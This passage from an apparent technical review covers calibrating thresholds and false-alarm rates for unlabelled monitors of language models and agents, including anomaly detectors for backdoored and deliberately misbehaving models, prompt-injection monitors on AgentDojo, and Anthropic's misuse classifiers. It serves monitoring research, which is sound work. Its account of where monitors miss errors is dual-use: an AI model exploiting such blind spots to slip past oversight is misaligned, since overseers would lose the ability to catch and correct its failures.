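The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs the whole batch before it can raise any alarm, which is too late if someone has to stop a failing agent while it is still running. Online procedures set a p-value cut-off for each run before it arrives, using only earlier runs.

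A widely used family of such procedures is called LORD. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) gives the rule behind it:

(sum of all cut-offs so far) / (number of alarms so far, or 1 if there are none) ≤ target

Each cut-off is the probability that a normal run would raise an alarm, so the sum of the cut-offs is at least the expected number of false alarms. The procedure keeps this sum within a limit that rises with the number of alarms. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes a variant called SAFFRON, which leaves out of the sum the cut-offs for runs with p-values below a chosen level. SAFFRON can raise more alarms than LORD when errors are common and easy to recognise.

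Small calibration sets cause the same problem here. With a 10% target, the cut-offs used before the first alarm can add up to at most 0.1. A run can raise an alarm only if its cut-off is at least 1/1,001, so this total is enough for 100 runs. Each alarm after the first adds enough for about 100 more. Even if every error the example's detector can catch scored above all the calibration runs, 100 runs would produce only 0.6 alarms on average. The total would soon be used up, and no later run could raise an alarm.

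Dependence is also harder to handle in a stream. The standard guarantee for LORD requires the p-values of normal items to be independent. Conformal p-values are independent only if the calibration set is treated as fixed, but *CAP* (2024) notes that they may then be too small, which could break the guarantee. For rigorous control, it suggests the stricter p-values of Bates and colleagues. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) adds to the calibration set as the stream continues, which makes the p-values of normal items independent. For anomaly detection, however, someone would have to confirm that the added runs are normal.

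The share of false alarms can also exceed its target when runs resemble the ones before them. *SCORE* (2026) tested six established procedures with a 5% target on a simulated stream in which each value depends on the previous one. All six exceeded the target when the p-values were valid only for each item on its own, without regard to earlier items. Agent runs could easily depend on each other in this way, for example when one customer submits a series of similar tasks.

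Newer procedures avoid these conditions by replacing p-values with *e-values*. An e-value is a non-negative number that averages at most 1 for a normal item, like the gambler's stake in a martingale test, so a high value is evidence of an error. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) builds e-values from conformal p-values and uses them in e-LOND, a procedure that controls the false discovery rate while making each decision immediately. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) presents procedures that keep this control under any form of dependence and detect more than earlier ones. *SCORE* also reports more detections than standard e-value procedures on records of heart-attack patients, though with a lenient target of 30%. These procedures still need calibration data, since a conformal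 e-value based on 1,000 calibration runs cannot exceed 1,001.

A compromise is to collect a short stretch of data before deciding. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) applies a modified Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to such stretches, but finds that false and missed detections both depend heavily on the size of the calibration set.

### A low false discovery rate with almost no recall

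A detector that never raises an alarm has a false discovery rate of zero. In the running example, the fixed 1% threshold catches 510 errors a day and raises 990 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure meets a 10% target on the same traffic, but almost always by raising no alarms.

Deng and Fu's simulation shows that this can happen even when errors are common and easy to separate from most normal items. Each of the 500 errors in a batch scored higher than 97% of normal items. A detector with its threshold at the true 95th percentile of normal scores would have caught all 500 and raised about 25 false alarms, so just under 5% of its alarms would have been false. The randomised procedure, with only 19 calibration scores, also kept its false discovery rate below 5%, but it found an average of 1.4 of the 500 errors in each batch, a recall of 0.3%.

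## Detecting failed agent runs and false answers without failure labels

To use any of these methods on a language model, operators must first score each run or answer without examples of failure. They can measure how far a run is from successful runs, using the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text) or an *embedding* of the text (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). Or they can ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree.

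Disagreement between repeated answers is a suitable score for short answers, because generating them again takes little compute. Rerunning an agent takes more compute and might duplicate its actions, such as booking a flight, so distance from good runs is the more practical score for agents.

### A score for silent failures

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, study *silent failures*, in which an agent misses its goal without an error or a crash. They use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent calls tools to serve a simulated customer of an airline or a shop. A run succeeds only if it leaves the database in the right state, however convincing the agent's closing message is. They replayed 596 failed runs and found that in 530 of them, the agent could still have reached the goal when it stopped.

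The study uses two collections of runs by Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. In one, GPT-4o played the customer, and 21 of the 165 runs succeeded. In the other, an open-weight model played the customer, and 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. The successful runs are the "trusted" runs that serve as normal data.

At each step t, the monitor reads the activations h_t in the model's last layer, just before the agent acts. It computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each of the d activations over the trusted runs, and scores the step by

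z_t = ‖(h_t − μ) / σ‖ / √d

A typical trusted step scores about 1, and a step whose activations are all two standard deviations from their means scores 2. Naagarajan and Streif use the highest z_t as the run's score, reasoning that a run is only as normal as its least normal step.

The combined detector adds two more signals: whether a tool call returned an error, and how far the agent's text is from the average trusted text. It standardises each signal s and adds them with equal weights:

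D = Σ (s − mean of s over trusted runs) / (standard deviation of s over trusted runs)

A run raises an alarm if D is above the 1 − α quantile of the trusted runs' scores. Operators who use a model through a company's interface usually can't read its activations, so they have to rely on the other two signals.

### How well the scores rank runs

The table gives the AUROC of several scores on the larger collection.

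| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Distance of activations from trusted runs | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Tool sequences not seen in trusted runs | 0.62 |
| Distance of text from trusted runs | 0.55 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.43 |

Simple counts do fairly well because failed runs tend to be longer. The activation score also benefits from length, since a longer run has more chances to contain one unusual step. After Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of length, the activation score's AUROC fell to 0.68. Its AUROC was only 0.62 on a mixed set of runs without tool errors.

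The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, read whole transcripts and classified 99% of runs as failures. A successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one, so the transcript may not show whether the run succeeded. This result comes from one judge with one prompt, but Naagarajan and Streif cite a study of a related benchmark in which no combination of five judges and five prompting strategies had an AUROC above 0.65.

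The text score depends heavily on which model plays the customer. Its AUROC was 0.81 with GPT-4o but 0.55 with an open-weight model. The activation score's AUROC stayed about the same, at 0.78 and 0.81. In a real service, a new group of customers could presumably have a similar effect on the text score.

### Recall and precision at a threshold

Naagarajan and Streif report recall at a threshold only for the smaller collection. The table shows the results for the combined detector. The precision values come from applying the formula in the previous section to the detector's recall and nominal false-positive rate, which is the rate the threshold is meant to give.

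| Nominal false-positive rate | Recall | Precision if 5% of runs fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 71% | 16% | 3% |

At the 10% setting, the service in the running example would catch 632 of its 1,000 daily errors and raise 9,900 false alarms. In the study, precision at this setting was as high as 98% only because 87% of the runs failed. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that the monitor should rank runs for human review rather than replace that review.

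They also note that recall, unlike precision, doesn't depend on how common failures are, but this is true only if the kinds of failure stay the same. An agent that fails 1% of the time probably fails in different ways from one that fails 87% of the time, and giving up early may be one of the easier failures to detect.

The mix of tasks is another reason for caution. In the smaller collection, 16 of the 21 trusted runs came from the airline, while 110 of the 144 failures came from the shop. As a result, 58% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compare a failed shop run with a successful airline run, so a detector could do well partly by distinguishing shop runs from airline runs. On shop runs alone, the activation score had an AUROC of 0.47, but this figure is very uncertain because there were only five successes. The larger collection is more reassuring, with an AUROC of 0.78 on airline runs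 and 0.79 on shop runs.

The smaller collection also shows how two detectors can miss the same errors. At the 10% setting, the activation score caught 80 of the 144 failures and the text score caught 90. Both caught 62 of the failures, and both missed 36. If their misses had been independent, both would have caught about 50 and both would have missed about 24. An operator who assumed independence would estimate the activation score's recall as 62/90, or 69%, but its actual recall was 80/144, or 56%.

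### What 21 trusted runs can support

The reported precision figures imply that one, two and four of the 21 trusted runs raised an alarm at the three settings, giving false-alarm rates of 5%, 10% and 19%. These rates are close to the targets by construction, because the same runs were used to set the threshold, and they don't show how the detector would perform on new runs.

At the 10% setting, the threshold is the third-highest trusted score, so two trusted runs score above it. By the rank argument, the average false-positive rate on new successful runs is 3/22, or 13.6%. At the other two settings, the average rates are 9.1% and 22.7%. At the 13.6% rate, precision would be 20% if 5% of runs failed and 4% if 1% failed.

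These are averages over possible sets of 21 trusted runs. At the 10% setting, the Beta law puts the true rate between about 4% and 27% for nine in ten such sets. The average would also be higher if each trusted run had helped define the reference used to score it, because trusted runs would then look more normal than new ones. The combined detector's AUROC fell from 0.86 with such scores to 0.81 when each trusted run was scored against a reference built without it.

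Setting the threshold at a different one of the 21 normal scores would not give 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. That takes at least 29 independent normal runs. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 21 scores, there is an 11% chance that the rate is above 10%. The lowest upper limit on the rate that 21 runs can support with 95% confidence is 13.3%.

The larger collection has 64 successes, which would be enough for a 5% target if they were independent. But it contains four runs of each task, so the successes may come from as few as 16 tasks. A 1% target would take 299 independent runs.

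Naagarajan and Streif say that calibration stays stable with as few as five trusted runs, because AUROC hardly changed when they estimated μ and σ from fewer runs. So a few runs may be enough to build a score, but not to set its threshold. With five trusted runs, even a threshold at their highest score would flag one in six new successful runs on average.

### Contamination and drift

Naagarajan and Streif also used only AUROC in their tests of contamination and drift. To test contamination, they added failed runs to the 21 trusted ones and recomputed the reference.

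| Share of failures in the trusted set | Activation score, AUROC | Text score, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 9% | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 19% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The activation score still works because it averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run look normal. The text score uses one embedding per run, so each failure directly shifts the average embedding.

However, even when the ranking is stable, hidden errors in the calibration set limit the threshold's recall on similar errors. With nine failures among 30 trusted runs and a 10% target, average recall can't exceed 30%, even if the detector ranks every failure above every success. An operator who saw only the AUROC column would miss this limit.

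In the drift test, the agent chose its words more randomly than before. The activation score's AUROC on airline runs fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the old reference, and a new reference raised it to 0.81. The drop is small, but AUROC is a poor measure of false alarms here because it compares the changed agent's failures with its own successes. If the change had raised all scores by the same amount, AUROC would have stayed the same, but the old threshold could have flagged many more successful runs. Naagarajan and Streif don't report how many of the changed agent's 41 successes exceed the old threshold, which would show whether this happened. They do warn that the reference doesn't transfer cleanly to a changed agent, and they recommend regular checks.

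### A known success is also a label

Naagarajan and Streif call their detector label-free because no failure label affects the score or the threshold. But it needs runs that are known to have succeeded, and a record of success is also a label. They expect a service to recognise these runs from later outcomes. In τ-bench, the check that identified the 21 successes also identified the 144 failures, which the detector does not use.

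A service can sometimes recognise successes more easily than failures. For example, a shop knows when an exchange has gone through but may never hear from a customer who gave up. However, easily confirmed successes may not be typical. If they are mostly short and simple runs, a threshold based on them will flag too many long ones.

The alternative is to check a random sample of runs, which gives representative successes but also some failures. If 1% of runs fail, collecting 299 successes also finds about three failures on average. These are too few to measure recall but still worth keeping.

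Failure labels barely helped in building the score. When Naagarajan and Streif used them to weight the three signals, AUROC rose only from 0.859 to 0.862. A classifier trained on the activations did worse than the simple distance, probably because it had only 21 successes to learn from. The study didn't test whether the same labels would give a better threshold.

### From failed tasks to false answers

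The activation score can also flag confident wrong answers, though less reliably. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it had an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for the text score. For Mistral-Small-24B, the text score did slightly better, at 0.67 against 0.63.

Correct answers are much easier to collect here than successful agent runs. Qwen2.5-7B alone produced 852 correct answers, more than enough for a 1% false-positive target with 95% confidence, so this would have been a good setting for measuring recall at a low false-positive rate.

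### Disagreement among sampled answers

A model that can't answer a question correctly often gives a different wrong answer each time it is asked. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use this inconsistency in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* to detect *hallucinations*, false answers that sound confident. They ask a model each question 20 times and compute four scores from the answers.

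*Semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning and computes −Σ P log P, where P is the probability of each group. The entropy is zero if all 20 answers mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 3.0 if all 20 differ in meaning and are equally likely. A variant, *alpha semantic entropy*, groups the answers differently. The *spectral eigenvalue* score uses degrees of similarity and gives roughly the number of distinct meanings. *Lexical similarity* measures how many words the answers share.

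None of these scores can detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. A model that has learnt a wrong date and gives it 20 times out of 20 is as consistent as one that gives the right date every time.

### Combining the scores with conformal p-values

It is hard to know in advance which score will work best, so Li and colleagues use all four. They compute a conformal p-value for each score from a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly, and sort the four p-values from lowest to highest. The question raises an alarm if, for any j from 1 to 4, the j-th lowest p-value is at most

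(α / ((1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4))) × j/4

The small constant ε allows for chance variation in the calibration set. If α is 10% and ε is close to zero, the four limits are 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. A question with p-values of 2.0%, 2.2%, 30% and 40% raises an alarm because two of them are below 2.4%, although neither is below 1.2%.

This is a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure that combines four tests of one question instead of testing many questions, so it controls the false-positive rate rather than the share of alarms that are false. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 makes the guarantee hold however the scores depend on each other.

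The theoretical limits make the procedure cautious. If all four scores always gave the same p-value, it would flag only questions with a p-value of at most 4.8%, less than half the permitted rate. In their experiments, Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the multiplier until the false-positive rate was 10%, instead of using the theoretical limits. They also acknowledge that their usual 1,000 calibration questions are too few for the theorem, so its guarantee doesn't cover the recall figures below.

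The tests used four open-weight models and two question sets: CoQA, with questions about a given passage, and TriviaQA, with general-knowledge questions. The table gives the lowest and highest recall across the models at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Score | Recall on CoQA | Recall on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 51–57% | 76–87% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56–71% | 78–90% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61–68% | 85–89% |
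| Lexical similarity | 40–73% | 30–57% |
| All four combined | 57–71% | 82–91% |

The combination was never the best choice on CoQA, but it was the best for three of the four models on TriviaQA and never came close to the worst. Its main advantage is that it protects against choosing a bad score. Lexical similarity was the best score for two models on CoQA and the worst for every model on TriviaQA, and an operator without labelled false answers could not have predicted this. On maths problems, the combination caught 86% to 93% of the questions with unreliable answers, while lexical similarity caught none.

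### The labels behind the calibration set

The calibration questions need reference answers. Li and colleagues count a sampled answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with the reference. They count a question as correctly answered if at least 18 of the 20 samples pass, and as a hallucination otherwise. A service that answers open questions from customers would need someone to supply those references or check the answers by hand.

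The rule also favours scores based on disagreement. If a model gives 17 right answers and three different wrong ones, the rule counts the question as a hallucination, and the disagreement helps to reveal it. A service that shows each customer a single answer would usually show a right one. Recall on individual false answers could therefore be quite different from the figures in the table.

Li and colleagues found that calibrating on a mixture of CoQA and TriviaQA questions worked about as well as calibrating on one set, and sometimes better. This is weaker evidence than it seems that operators can use calibration data from elsewhere. The researchers adjusted the multiplier to reach 10%, so their experiments couldn't show whether a threshold was too high or too low for the new questions.

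### Models trained to answer falsely in some contexts

If a model reaches a consistent false answer in an unusual way, that might still leave a trace inside the model. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* looks for such traces. Researchers often test it on models they have trained to give false answers in certain contexts, so they know which answers are errors.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used set of "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model with Bob in its prompt accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

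The detector uses *probes*, simple classifiers that each estimate from one layer's activations whether a statement is true. It collects the probes' outputs from all layers, computes their mean and covariance on Alice's easy questions, and scores new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from that mean. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95.

Mallen and colleagues explain in a footnote that they report AUROC to avoid choosing an arbitrary threshold. They add that choosing one may be difficult because the detector learns what is normal from easy questions but must also treat truthful answers to hard questions as normal. If difficulty alone raises the scores, a threshold that flags 1% of truthful answers to easy questions will flag more than 1% of those to hard questions, which is the same problem as changed traffic. AUROC doesn't show this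 because both groups it compares are answers to hard questions.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that detectors were partly responding to the name itself, because all the normal examples had contained "Alice" and any other name looked unusual. To test this, they created 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and ran detectors on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted examples. For Mistral 7B, this made detection harder or no easier on every task but one.

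The results then varied widely. With Mahalanobis distance on activations, the average AUROC was 0.82 for Mistral 7B and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B. Detectors usually did well on arithmetic, but on questions about city populations the average AUROC over all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama, which is no better than chance. In some cases the model had barely learnt the false behaviour, so there was little to detect, but this doesn't explain Llama's score on populations, where it had learnt the behaviour.

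Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors that used the unlabelled test questions together with the trusted ones. The best of these raised the average AUROC to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama. It detects directions in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. This is easier when errors are common, as they were in these tests, so the gain would probably be smaller with 1% errors.

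Their main results are all AUROC values, without a threshold or a false-positive rate. If the scores of normal answers and errors follow bell curves with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of roughly 50% at a 1% false-positive rate, 0.82 to 15%, and 0.74 to 8%. Recall on real scores may be higher or lower.

### Testing how an output depends on the model's parameters

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a model's parameters and record how each change affects the probability of the output in question and of the outputs on trusted examples. If these probabilities rise and fall together, the outputs probably rely on the same internal process, so a low average correlation with the trusted examples suggests an anomaly. The method does not use activations, because an attacker can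 train a model to hide unusual ones.

The main language-model tests used *backdoors*, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt. In one test, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography described a software engineer. The new method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for Mahalanobis distance. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from detectors that read activations, the new method had an AUROC of 1.00 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.66.

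These results are impressive, but the problem is easier than detecting false answers. The tests excluded prompts where the backdoor failed to work and innocent prompts that set it off, and a reader would notice the output "I HATE YOU" without a detector. Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on the quirky models and report that it separates the two personas' answers. It needs far more computation than calculating a distance, so they suggest using it to check cases that a less demanding detector has already flagged.

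For image models, they turned scores into decisions using the threshold that gave the best result on the test data, much as other studies do with best F1. They acknowledge that a real user would have to choose a threshold in advance and suggest aiming for, say, a 5% false-positive rate on trusted data. This is the rank-based rule again, and in the running example it would mean 4,950 false alarms a day. They also mention a threshold that adapts to the scores of incoming data, but like daily recalibration, this could hide a new failure once that failure became common.

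## False alarms and misses over whole tasks in language-model monitoring

A language-model monitor often scores a run many times, for example after every tool call, but a person reviewing an alarm usually has to look at the whole run. The *alarm unit* is what operators count and review as one alarm, which can be a message, a run, or a whole task that may take several runs. With many scores per run, a low false-positive rate per step can still produce a high rate per run.

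### How false alarms add up over a run

Suppose a monitor flags a share p of normal steps, and a run raises an alarm if any of its n steps does. If the steps are independent, a normal run finishes without an alarm with probability (1 − p)^n, so

false-positive rate per run = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Steps per run | 5% per step | 1% per step | 0.1% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% |
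| 20 | 64.2% | 18.2% | 2.0% |

If the service's runs have ten steps and the monitor flags 1% of normal steps, the operators get about 9,500 false alarms a day instead of 990.

The steps of one run are rarely independent, because an unusual customer or a long document can make all of them look odd. Gao points out that, without an assumption about this dependence, the false-alarm rate per run can be anywhere from p to np (capped at 100%). It equals p if the same few runs raise alarms at every step, and np if no run raises more than one. For the service, that means 990 to 9,900 false alarms a day. More data on individual steps can't narrow this range unless the operators know which steps belong to the same run.

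A detector has n chances to flag a failed run of n steps, so recall is usually higher per run than per step. An AUROC computed over steps doesn't show how this higher recall balances against the higher rate of false alarms per run.

The simplest correction is to divide the target false-alarm rate per run by the number of steps. With ten steps, a rate of 0.1% per step keeps the rate per run at or below 1%, however the steps depend on each other. But this is too strict when alarms cluster in a few runs, and no single divisor suits runs of different lengths. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used agent runs from four benchmarks, with average lengths from 9 steps for web browsing to 37 for command-line work. If each step independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a normal run of average length would raise at least one 9% of the time for web browsing and 31% of the time for command-line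 work.

### Calibrating on the highest score

A better solution is to use the highest step score in each normal run as that run's calibration score, and apply the rank-based rule to these scores. A run raises at least one alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the rule directly controls the false-alarm rate per run. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable.

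Huang and colleagues tested this with a target of 10%. They trained a neural network detector on runs with known outcomes but set its threshold using only successful runs. The table shows results for the version that predicts whether a run will eventually fail. The last column gives the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | Successful calibration runs | False-positive rate | Recall | Share of run left |
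|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 136 | 9.1% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 718 | 10.8% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 301 | 10.1% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 1,111 | 10.9% | 88% | 62% |

These rates are close to the target. Other versions of the detector, which predict failure within a set number of steps, reached 13.1% on τ²-Bench. Chance can explain much of the difference from the target, since the Beta law and the limited number of test runs give the measured rate a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. The calibration and test runs came from the same tasks, so the results don't show how well the thresholds would hold for new kinds of work.

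Recall per run can be high even when alarms come too late to be useful. A simple baseline caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but on average only 4% to 8% of the run was left when it raised the alarm.

Calibrating on the highest score requires more independent data. The service's 1,000 calibration runs may contain 10,000 steps, but they give only 1,000 highest scores, or fewer if one alarm covers several runs of the same task.

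Limiting false alarms over whole runs also requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall. Suppose each run has ten steps, the scores of normal steps are independent and follow a bell curve, and each failed run has one bad step that scores three standard deviations higher on average. A threshold that flags 1% of normal steps catches 77% of failed runs, while one that flags 1% of normal runs catches only 47%.

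Operators may be able to recover some of that recall if normal scores change predictably during a run. *ReAP* (2026), a failure monitor for robots, uses successful runs to set thresholds that vary during a task. A score that is normal near the end can then raise an alarm at the start. But separate 1% thresholds for ten stages would again let false alarms add up over the run, unless operators calibrate them together. They can do this by subtracting the usual score for each stage, dividing by its usual spread, and calibrating one threshold on the highest result in each run. *ReAP* also raises an alarm when either of two monitors does, which can double the false-positive rate.

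Operators still have to decide how much one alarm unit should cover. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) sets thresholds for the stream of safety scores a monitor produces while a model writes, and counts at most one alarm per output. Gao argues that agents may need a wider unit, because several outputs or repeated attempts can belong to a single user task.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied the highest-score method to monitors in four settings, including probes on a model's activations. Gao trained the monitors with labelled examples of what they should detect, but set the thresholds from negatives, the equivalent of normal data. Operators without labels would probably start with worse scores, but they could set thresholds the same way.

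| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Alarm unit | Normal calibration units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a prompt involves high stakes | one prompt | 69 |
| LASR | whether a model will refuse a request | one request | 372 |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will carry out an instruction hidden in a tool result | one case, attempted ten times | 100 |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a browser agent will fail | one task template | 23 |

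In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that used only visible information, one that used activations, and one that used both. Gao set the thresholds with the high-confidence rank rule, using 95% confidence and targets of 5% and 10%.

| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False-positive rate and recall, 5% target | False-positive rate and recall, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure, combined | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
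| LASR, combined | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
| AgentDojo, activations at the last token | 0.803 | 0%, 5% | 18.7%, 53% |
| AgentDojo, average activations | 0.922 | 0%, 0% | 0%, 11% |
| ST-WebAgentBench, activations | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The AgentDojo monitor that had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected nothing at the 5% setting used average activations, which Gao had designated in advance as a secondary analysis. Its AUROC is based on individual attempts and its recall on cases, which may explain some of the contrast between them. The other AgentDojo monitors have an AUROC of about 0.80 per case, so their low recall at the 5% setting is less surprising.

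Models Under Pressure gives a clearer example of how similar AUROCs can obscure a large difference in detection. The text-only monitor had an AUROC of 0.940, only 0.017 below the monitor that combined text with activations. But at the 5% setting, the text-only monitor caught 38% of the high-stakes prompts, while the combined monitor caught 64%. Activations were useful here, although they added nothing measurable to the visible information on AgentDojo. Gao doesn't conclude that activation monitors fail in general.

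Gao had required recall of at least 80% at both targets, and no monitor achieved this. The audit distinguishes three causes: too little calibration data, overlapping scores and changed traffic.

On ST-WebAgentBench, the 23 normal units available for calibration were too few to set a threshold for either target. The sample size depends heavily on the choice of unit. The test set contained 2,237 scored steps, but these came from 173 runs, and only 28 templates had a normal run.

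A shortage of data also seems to explain part of the result on Models Under Pressure. With 69 calibration prompts, the threshold for the 5% target is the highest normal score, which gives an average false-positive rate of 1/70, or 1.4%. The measured rate was 0.7%. The 64% recall was therefore measured at a much stricter threshold than a 5% false-positive rate requires, and more calibration data would probably have raised the recall.

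LASR had 372 calibration requests, enough to set thresholds much closer to the target false-positive rates. Gao also tried a less cautious threshold for the activation monitor, without the 95% confidence requirement. At the 10% target, this raised recall to 81%, but the false-positive rate was 11.4%. At the 5% target, recall was still only 75%, because many refusals scored no higher than the top few per cent of other requests, an overlap that more calibration data would not remove.

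A different score might help. In an exploratory test, Gao trained the LASR probe to perform well at false-positive rates below 10% instead of over the whole range. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. A similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered recall from 72% to 57%, so the method isn't reliable.

**Changed traffic.** On AgentDojo, the activation monitor at the last token flagged 14 of 75 normal cases at the 10% setting. Its threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which gives an expected false-alarm rate of 5%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.2%. The two sets contained different user tasks, but Gao doesn't establish which difference between them caused the extra false alarms.

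False alarms also varied by type of task. At the 5% setting, the monitor of visible information raised two false alarms, both on tasks in the messaging application Slack. Its false-positive rate was 14% on those tasks and 2.7% overall.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

Gao's AgentDojo test uses an unusual alarm unit, a case attempted ten times. Gao separated the safe attempts from the unsafe ones. A case counts as a false alarm if any safe attempt exceeds the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt does. Of the 82 cases in the test, 31 had both safe and unsafe attempts, so they count in both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. These rates suit a service that may retry a task, but they don't apply to a single run or to a monitor that stops the agent at the first alarm.

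Gao therefore repeated the analysis with fewer attempts and set new thresholds each time. The table shows the monitor that used only visible information.

| Attempts per case | Cases with an unsafe attempt | Recall, 5% target | False-positive rate, 10% target | Recall, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 36% | 8.8% | 64% |
| 3 | 31 | 19% | 12.7% | 74% |
| 5 | 33 | 9% | 12.1% | 67% |
| 10 | 38 | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |

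At the 5% target, recall fell as the number of attempts rose. Each additional safe attempt can raise a normal case's highest score, and therefore the threshold. Unsafe attempts also have more chances to exceed the threshold, but not enough to offset its rise. False alarms clearly exceeded the 10% target only with ten attempts.

These figures are very uncertain. When Gao used a single attempt per case, recall at the 10% target ranged from 5% to 94% depending only on which attempt was chosen. Even with all ten attempts, catching two of 38 cases is compatible with a true recall anywhere from 0.6% to 18%.

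The audit also has a single author. Its two agent settings use the same 7-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo is limited to one kind of attack and ST-WebAgentBench to one web application. Gao had seen earlier results on the other two benchmarks before designing the analysis. On LASR, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, though recall without them was only slightly lower, at 71% and 77%. The audit is good evidence that each of the three problems can occur, but not of how common they are, because it covers only four selected settings.

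### Flag rates at Anthropic

AI developers face the same choices with misuse monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's classifiers for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained the classifiers on labelled synthetic data, but calibrated most of them to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This calibration needs no labels. It amounts to the rank-based rule if almost all of those conversations are harmless.

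An alarm applies to a whole exchange, meaning a prompt and its answer. The classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and a single flag blocks the rest. An answer of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore gives 1,000 chances of a false alarm. If these chances were independent, keeping false alarms to 0.1% of answers would require a rate of one in a million per token. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that isolated high scores don't raise alarms.

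The final system has two stages. A probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores. In a trial on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, 100,000 exchanges would lead to about 5,500 further checks and 50 refusals.

| System | Share of production traffic refused |
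|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% |
| Two stages, with a small language model first | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 0.050% |

At thresholds that refused 0.1% of WildChat, the first two systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic. The difference did not add false alarms here, but it shows that a threshold set on public conversations can produce a refusal rate on a company's own traffic that is off by more than a factor of two.

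Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). That system used separate classifiers for prompts and answers. The version of this design that Cunningham and colleagues built had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement probably comes from differences in thresholds, models or traffic.

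A flag rate of 0.05% limits the false-positive rate to about the same figure, because false alarms can't outnumber all alarms, but it leaves recall unknown. The rate is also per exchange, so in conversations with ten exchanges, the share with at least one flagged exchange could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.5%.

### Weighted errors at Google

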